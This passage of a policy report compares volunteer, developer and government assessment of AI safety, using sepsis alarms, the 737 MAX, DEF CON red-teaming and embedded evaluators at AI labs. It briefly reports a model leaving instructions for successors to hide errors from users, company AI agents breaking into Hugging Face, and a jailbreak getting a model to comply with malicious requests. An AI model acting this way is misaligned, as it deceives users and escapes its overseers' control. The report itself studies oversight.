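| The algorithm, its data, software and hardware | 19 | Protect against harm when conditions drift away from the training data | The model still works when a pandemic changes the mix of patients |
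| The safeguards around the algorithm | 11 | Tolerate incorrect outputs | A nurse still checks a patient whom the model has missed |
| The whole product in its setting | 14 | Make only reasonable safety-related demands on people | Nurses can answer every alert on a busy night |

On the last of these examples, the authors add that nobody can make a system safe by asking people to do unreasonable things.

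Each objective comes with an explanation of why it matters and suggestions for meeting it, but users have to supply the evidence and explain how they have interpreted words like "appropriate" and "suitable" in their own case. A less critical system needs less evidence, but every objective still applies. Users are also asked to record why they decided against any technique that could have increased confidence in the system, so that an independent reviewer can judge whether they have done enough.

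Volunteers can write such a guide in their spare time much more easily than they can assess a particular system. The authors needed no patient records or source code. They could spend a year or two on each version, and an objective does not go out of date each time a developer updates a model. But someone else has to apply the guide to a real system, collect the evidence and decide whether it is good enough. The authors accept no liability and tell readers to get professional advice. In 2022 they wrote that several projects had used the objectives, but that the case for them was still much stronger in theory than in practice. The fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), largely leaves out legal requirements, staff competence and the details of certification, all of which an assessor may have to deal with.

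Other specialists seem to value the guide. The University of York, which publishes its own guidance on the safety of autonomous systems, recommends that readers also know the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guide, though four of its 33 contributors worked at York. The club's *Safety Systems* (2025) reports that a group on safe AI, which started in 2024, is building on the earlier work.

The new group has plenty of work to do. At a Safety-Critical Systems Club seminar in November 2026, summarised in the club's *Safety Assurance for AI Systems*, Simon Burton of York argued that established standards, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, assume engineers can specify in advance how software will behave. Engineers often can't do this for machine learning.

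### The 2023 public test of chatbots

Some volunteers have tested AI directly. At DEF CON in 2023, a White House-backed contest invited hackers and the public to make chatbots misbehave. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 participants, including 220 students whom an organiser flew in, and 17,469 conversations averaging about nine messages each. Each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The 21 challenges included finding credit card details and getting a model to make discriminatory statements.

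Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today reported that they found it rather hard to trick the chatbots into breaking their own rules but easy to get them to state falsehoods. These results are out of date because developers have since replaced the models many times.

The contest, a model-level assessment, is still a useful example of how a crowd can test broadly but not deeply. If everyone used one 50-minute slot, participants spent about 1,870 hours in total, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. An employee with a year could trace a weakness to its cause and test whether a repair worked, which nobody can do in 50 minutes. But the contest drew on more than two thousand people's ideas about what to try.

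The testers were volunteers, but the analysis was not entirely separate from the companies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the final report, which was written by people from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google. Cohere and Google both had models in the test. The authors said they had worked independently, and they showed the report to partners in industry, government and civil society before publication.

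In 2024, the organisers required participants to find flaws that a model's documentation did not already cover, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A single clever trick was no longer enough, and testers had to compare what a developer had documented with what the model did, which is closer to a real assessment. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* called the new focus on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

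### Do unpaid experts agree?

Volunteers can evidently do expert work in large quantities and on time if someone organises them well. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, unpaid reviewers decide which papers to accept. In 2021 it had more than 8,000 reviewers for 9,122 papers, and about two months after the submission deadline, 99.7 percent of the papers had at least three reviews. Machine-learning researchers have also used the conference to test whether different volunteers reach the same judgment, which matters to anyone who relies on their work.

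*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which conference organisers chose 10 percent of papers at random and gave each to two separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35 percent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, compared with 77 percent under random decisions.

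The figure of 23 percent slightly understates how often the committees disagreed, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 27 percent, compared with the 39 percent expected by chance. But many of the disagreements were mild. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, 48 percent of the answers described the paper as borderline.

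In a similar experiment at the conference in 2014, two committees judged the same 170 of 1,678 submissions and disagreed on 26 percent of the papers that the organisers could compare (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The number of submissions grew more than fivefold by 2021 with no clear change in consistency, so volunteer review does not necessarily become less reliable as it expands. However, the 2021 experiment added about 10 percent to the workload, and the organisers had to recruit more reviewers to cover it.

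Whether volunteers spot a problem depends heavily on which volunteers look. In the result most relevant to safety, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for possible ethical problems and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. In some of the split decisions, one committee had also found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

Adding volunteers makes a group more likely to find a given fault, because only one of them has to demonstrate it, even if all the others miss it. If each reviewer independently has a 40 percent chance of noticing a particular fault in a sepsis alarm, the chance that at least one notices it is 64 percent with two reviewers and 92 percent with five. The real gain would be smaller, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

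However, a hospital cannot put much weight on a panel's verdict that the alarm is safe enough if another panel might well have decided the opposite.

Paying reviewers might not resolve their disagreements. The NeurIPS experiment had no paid group for comparison, and experts disagree in other fields too. NeurIPS reviewers also judge how interesting a paper is, which is more subjective than whether an alarm missed a patient. A safety panel with clear criteria might agree more often.

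### Suitable and unsuitable tasks

Volunteers are well suited to work in which a single sound observation is useful by itself, such as looking for faults or writing guidance. They are also well suited to giving second opinions, provided that a hospital treats a serious objection differently from an approval. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same paper, it accepted the paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for that reason. A hospital could adopt the exception for fatal flaws. A volunteer panel's approval would not be enough to put an alarm into use, but if the panel found a serious fault, the hospital would not use the alarm until someone had dealt with the fault.

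Volunteer groups are poorly suited to continuous monitoring. Franklin's experienced volunteers were asking for more assignments, and some had stayed for two years, but its organisers still chose to pay companies to watch the networks. Someone has to recheck a sepsis alarm whenever the vendor changes the model or the hospital changes the alarm threshold, and a volunteer with a day job cannot promise to be free that week.

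Volunteers could review confidential evidence, though it would be difficult. NeurIPS reviewers read unpublished papers in confidence, and some of Franklin's recruits held security clearances. But leaked patient records or source code could do far more damage than a leaked research paper, and the experts best able to read a developer's code may well work for its competitors.

Formal responsibility should stay with people who have the authority to act and must answer for the result. Volunteers can tell a hospital that its alarm misses too many patients, but they cannot order the vendor to repair it or the ward to switch it off. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guide rightly disclaims liability for systems the club had never seen. A hospital that follows the guide, or any volunteer's advice, still needs a named person to decide whether the alarm goes into use.

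## The case for assessment by developers and operators

Vendors can repair an unsafe model themselves, and hospitals can stop using it. People who would leave assessment mainly to developers and operators also argue that these groups know the system best, have the most data, computing power and staff, and can test it from the first design until it is retired.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. If they find a dangerous behaviour that late, they can do little except recommend a delay, whereas a developer that finds it halfway through training can change the training.

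Developers sometimes find and publish embarrassing faults. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI disclosed that during training its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone with only black-box access to the finished model would probably never have discovered this.

Developers also have far more staff. CNBC (2026) reported that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. In medicine, Epic's own accuracy figures were roughly correct for its revised sepsis model, but not for the original model at Michigan's hospital.

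Developers have reason to be careful because an unsafe product can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a company under pressure to release a product may accept a risk that the people exposed to it would not.

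### How outside assessors fit in

Developers who favour internal assessment still see a role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI companies, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members assess their models. They first test whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and then whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Forum says that outside assessment can complement this internal work but not replace it, and can serve three functions.

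The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the company's own work. They may rerun its tests, especially if a result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. They may ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a model that knows a lot about pathogens might simply be good at microbiology. Or they may follow the company's reasoning from the test results to its decision to release the model. The Forum acknowledges that these checks have limits. Rerunning tests is expensive, and a model may answer differently the second time. Reviewing a test's design will not catch mistakes in how the test was run, and documents show how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

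The second function, which the Forum calls robustness, is to examine the same safety claims by different methods. Assessors might design their own tests or try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. If several groups reach the same conclusion in different ways, the company can be more confident in it. The Forum would also let a company's own staff do this work if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests, although IEEE would call their independence only conditional.

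The third function, supplementation, means supplying expertise or staff the company lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company to use. The Forum acknowledges that this has less to do with judging the company's safety claims, so a company that hires such specialists has not necessarily had an independent assessment.

The sepsis alarm shows how much the choice between these functions can matter. If Epic had asked outsiders only to check its figures for the original model, using its data and its definition of sepsis, they would probably have confirmed them. The Michigan researchers found the problem when they used a different definition and data from their own patients. According to the Forum, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, and provide only the minimum information necessary. A developer could therefore get an honest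 but favourable assessment by asking a narrow question.

### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

Two AI companies have since promised outsiders a closer view. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page White House accord. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC. It leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

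Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. This partly concedes the case for developers, since outsiders have to go inside the company to learn what its staff already know. A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic had said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models.

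OpenAI's arrangements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November, involve four organisations with separate tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and assess whether OpenAI would notice. It has a team of six for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
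- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

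In the Forum's terms, Transluce's task is mostly confirmation and Goodfire's looks like supplementation. Apollo and METR come closer to testing for robustness.

The table compares the terms of three of these agreements. Its sources are Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages from OpenAI and Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

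| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Four agreed claims, using selected models and data |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
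| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. All three assessors may tell the public about restrictions that affected their work. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

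METR has the most generous terms of Anthropic's evaluators. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees can talk to METR's team much as they would to a colleague. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. SecureBio's terms are stricter. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

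OpenAI's terms are much tighter. Apollo may talk only to approved employees, and if anyone else approaches its team, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. A critic told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi welcomed the work but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

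Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports the idea that useful oversight requires inside knowledge. But bank examiners answer to a public authority with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but could not force Anthropic to let it stay.

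In November METR published an earlier study, separate from the embedded team's work, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

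A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, though she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for keeping something from competitors does not justify withholding it from Parliament.

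Still, METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Embedded assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

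### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation has much longer experience of relying on a manufacturer's own experts. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, cannot check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it authorise the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking of designs and tests against its rules. The FAA used to appoint these people itself, and they reported to its engineers. In 2009 Boeing joined a system called Organization Designation Authorization, under which it selected them and they reported to its managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and fewer than 50 people in the FAA's local office oversaw them.

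Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, the MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading.

The US House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), described heavy commercial pressure. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. In 2013 Boeing employees proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training.

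Some of the pressure reached the people who were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), conducted by aviation authorities from several countries, also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised engineers.

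The FAA did not get all the information it needed. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS moved the aircraft's tail surface without a command, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, although some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about it. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need.

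Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept it. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a maker of large airliners selects to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who put undue pressure on these employees can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA may not delegate certain decisions about critical systems until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, the kind of assumption that failed with MCAS.

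These reforms have not removed the conflict of interest. In 2024, an expert panel established by the same law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation less likely but still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

Delegation also has defenders. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that dismantling it would not make flying safer. US airlines had not had a major fatal crash since 2009, under a certification system that relied heavily on manufacturers' employees. Defenders can also argue that an FAA engineer working from the same incomplete documents might have made the same mistakes.

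That last argument is only partly convincing. The FAA's representatives inside Boeing were there to know what the documents left out, and some did know, but the information still did not reach the FAA. The record suggests that inside experts can do most of the technical work, as long as their employer cannot punish them for unwelcome findings and someone outside receives the evidence as well as the conclusion.

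AI companies' internal safety teams have fewer protections than the reformed aviation system provides. Embedded assessors have one advantage over these teams, because another organisation employs them and sets their pay. But no public authority backs METR or Apollo, and both still rely on employees who may fear for their jobs.

### What hospitals and utilities can check themselves

Operators depend on suppliers too, but they can measure what a product does in their own building without seeing its source code. A hospital can run a sepsis alarm silently for some months and compare its scores with what happened to the patients, as Mass General Brigham did. It can then choose a threshold and count how many alerts each nurse would receive. It can also disconnect the laboratory's data feed in a test system to see whether staff would notice.

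Many hospitals do some assessment of the predictive models they use. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65 percent of the hospitals in a national survey used such models. Of those, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent had checked for bias. About four in five used models from the company that supplied their health records system, which suggests that one supplier often controls both the model and the system around it.

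Small hospitals have too few cases, as well as too few staff, to assess a sepsis alarm precisely. If a hospital admits 3,000 patients a year and 3 percent of them develop sepsis, a full year of silent testing would provide only 90 cases. If the alarm caught 54 of them, or 60 percent, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 70 percent. The hospital could rule out a very bad alarm but could not tell a good one from a mediocre one, and the supplier might update the model before the year was over. Pooling results with similar hospitals would help.

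A water utility that uses AI to control pumps or chemical doses will find it hard to assess the system's safety, because the failures that matter most are rare. If the system runs for a year without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as one every four months, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Waiting for more evidence would expose the town to that risk. The utility can instead let the AI recommend doses while a person makes the decisions, and compare the two. It can also install a separate device that blocks any dose outside safe limits, and have staff practise running the plant by hand. These precautions work even if nobody at the utility understands the model.

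Operators usually cannot find out why a model fails, what data the supplier used to train it, or which other customers have had the same problem. They may not know that the supplier has changed the model. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of every update, allow time to test the new version beside the old one, report failures elsewhere, and let the operator share results. A large hospital group may be able to get these terms. A town of 1,500 people has little bargaining power and would probably have to negotiate through an association of utilities.

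## The case for assessment by government bodies

A government can require companies by law to report failures, hand over evidence and take an unsafe product out of use, so it does not have to negotiate for these terms.

In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had required companies to report such crashes since 2021, but Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not told it about the dragging either, which Cruise denied. Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing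 a false report. California could take the cars off the road without a published study or Cruise's consent, although it acted only after somebody had been badly hurt.

Governments can also use information they would not give to volunteers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that working out how AI could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive details about methods and likely attackers. A state body can design its tests around those details.

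Finally, ministers answer to voters. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he wants an international agreement on AI in 2027. If he does not act on the warning, Parliament and the public can hold him accountable.

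The bodies that test the most advanced AI models mostly cannot compel anyone to act. Sector regulators can, but they deal with particular products such as aircraft, reactors, cars and medical devices. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor, while NHTSA lets carmakers certify their own cars but can order a recall.

### The British and American AI institutes

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

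The table compares British and American figures. The British figures come from AISI, DSIT (2026) and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

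| | AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million, plus an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million, the same for three years running |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of AISI's number |
| Legal powers | No direct regulatory powers | None that oblige companies or other agencies to act on its findings |
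| Access to models | Agreements with the major developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Publication | Publishes test results and reports of its own incidents | Stopped publishing assessments in June 2026 |

Comparisons of the two budgets vary. ABC News reports that the American budget is about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer reports that AISI's is almost six times the US centre's. The difference may come partly from what each counts. Congress gave the centre's parent agency $55 million for work on AI, including $10 million for the centre, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), but the think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. On any of these figures, the centre is very small for the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

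A recent British assessment tested whether AI models could break into a well-defended company network without human help. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, helped review its defences. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research department's computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody had planted a weakness for them to find.

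In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The results are impressive, but the conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The NCSC told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably get into any hardened organisation.

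Zero Energy tests models on a fictional network, so a water utility can learn from it that attackers may soon have a cheap and very capable tool, but not whether its own pumps are safe. AISI acknowledged in an early essay that the science was too new for tests like these to certify a system as safe.

The US centre published similar work before it stopped. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models, so the centre did not need the company's cooperation.

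FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale AI has since produced with the centre. The test gives agencies a new way to measure a model, but it is not the government's published judgment of any model.

The centre has also done some work closer to system-level assessment. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, test AI in the agencies' everyday work before they rely on it. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the two bodies also planned checklists for other agencies.

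### How the FDA reviews a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews particular medical products, and a company usually cannot sell one that carries more than minimal risk without its permission. There are three main routes:

- **Premarket approval** is for the highest-risk devices. The company must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which usually means clinical trials.
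- **De Novo classification** is for devices of low or moderate risk when nothing similar is on the market. The FDA sets conditions that later devices of the same type must also meet.
- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law, requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

The FDA cleared more than 95 percent of the AI devices on its public list through the 510(k) route. The evidence for AI software is often a test on stored scans or records for which experts have already established the right answers. The company does not normally have to show that patients did better when doctors used the product.

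The FDA has reviewed at least one sepsis product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which it authorised through the De Novo route in April 2024. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava et al., 2024) describes a study of 3,457 patients, including 698 in an external validation group. In that group, the product predicted sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, with an AUROC of 0.81. It is for patients whose doctor already suspects an infection and has ordered a blood culture.

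This process settled two questions that had caused years of argument over Epic's alarm. Prenosis had to specify which patients its product was for, so nobody can mistake it for a warning that comes before the doctor suspects sepsis. It also had to measure the product against a stated definition of sepsis. The evidence still came largely from the company, whose employees helped write the paper, but a regulator examined it before the product went on sale.

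Hospitals had installed Epic's original alarm without any such review, and legal authority does little for patients if the regulator doesn't apply it to a widely used product. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, if they can check the basis of its advice themselves. In 2022 the FDA issued nonbinding guidance that treated sepsis alarm software as a medical device. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026.

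### How often companies tested AI devices on patients

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker and other academics examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024 to see what evidence companies had provided. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 percent), stated that there had been none for 218, and did not make clear whether there had been one for the remaining 180.

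Most of the reported studies were also fairly weak evidence of how a device would work in practice. Only 41 of the 505 were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data, and only 12 were randomised. About one device in 75 had a randomised study.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, covered 691 devices, six of which had data from randomised trials. Fewer than 1 percent of the devices' summaries reported patient outcomes. About 95 percent gave no demographic information about the people in the data, so a hospital could not tell whether those people resembled its own patients.

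All these figures come from public summaries, which may leave out evidence that the FDA saw. A missing trial is also not always a fault. Stored scans are a good way to test a program that measures heart volume, but stored records cannot show whether nurses will respond to a sepsis alarm.

Some evidence suggests that the missing tests matter. Lee and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. The devices also differ in other ways, including how many hospitals use them, so this does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls.

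The FDA has adapted to software that changes after it goes on sale. Since a December 2022 change in the law, a company can submit a plan listing the updates it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. This partly addresses the National Academies committee's worry about re-certifying models that developers keep changing.

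The FDA regulates the product but does not generally supervise how a hospital uses it, so the law mostly leaves hospitals to check thresholds and staffing locally.

### Academics who advise regulators

Governments can use both their own staff and academics. Several regulators already bring in outside experts for a few days or weeks a year.

| Panel | Members | Pay | Force of its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
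| FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee | Nine core voting members, mainly clinicians and researchers, with others added for particular meetings | A daily rate and travel costs | Advisory |
| US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Up to 15 nuclear engineers and scientists from universities, laboratories and industry | A daily rate and travel costs | Advisory, but its reports on licence applications are public |
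| Scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | Up to 60 experts who are independent of AI developers | No salary; payment for particular tasks | Advisory, but a formal alert can lead to an investigation |

The FDA's committee first met in November 2024 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI. It considers general questions about digital products, and most 510(k) applications never go before any outside panel.

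The FDA usually follows its committees' advice, at least on drugs. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the agency's actions agreed with 262 of 298 committee votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA followed 97 percent of the favourable votes but only 67 percent of the unfavourable ones. Experts on these panels therefore have influence, but less when they oppose a drug.

The reactor committee has a stronger position because Congress wrote it into law in 1957. The Atomic Energy Act has long required it to review applications to build or run a nuclear power plant, so the regulator must hear the committee's advice even if it then rejects it. A similar rule for AI in hospitals could require an outside panel to review each new type of alarm and publish its opinion before the regulator decides.

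The European panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model, and may appoint panel members to help. National authorities can also ask the panel's experts for help, and may have to pay a fee.

These arrangements solve several problems that academics and volunteers have when they work alone. The government can obtain the documents, check members for conflicts of interest and impose rules on secrecy. The experts keep their university posts, so they do not depend on the regulator for a living. But the panels meet too rarely to recheck a product after every update, and their members mostly read evidence prepared by a company or the regulator's staff.

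### Pay and recruitment

Governments struggle to match private-sector pay for people who understand advanced AI. In 2026 the ordinary pay scale for US federal employees topped out at about $197,000 a year, and AISI has advertised technical posts at up to roughly £145,000. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. He suggested bringing talented people into government for short "tours of duty".

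The bill before that committee would give the US centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. Assessors must pay for computing power as well as staff. AISI has warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, because a model may succeed only when it has enough computing power to keep trying (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

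Britain has shown that a government can recruit technical experts if it wants to. AISI built up a technical staff of more than 100 in about two and a half years, and its senior people include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But recruiting from the industry reduces an assessor's independence, especially if staff expect to go back, which is more likely when their appointments are short.

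### Political control

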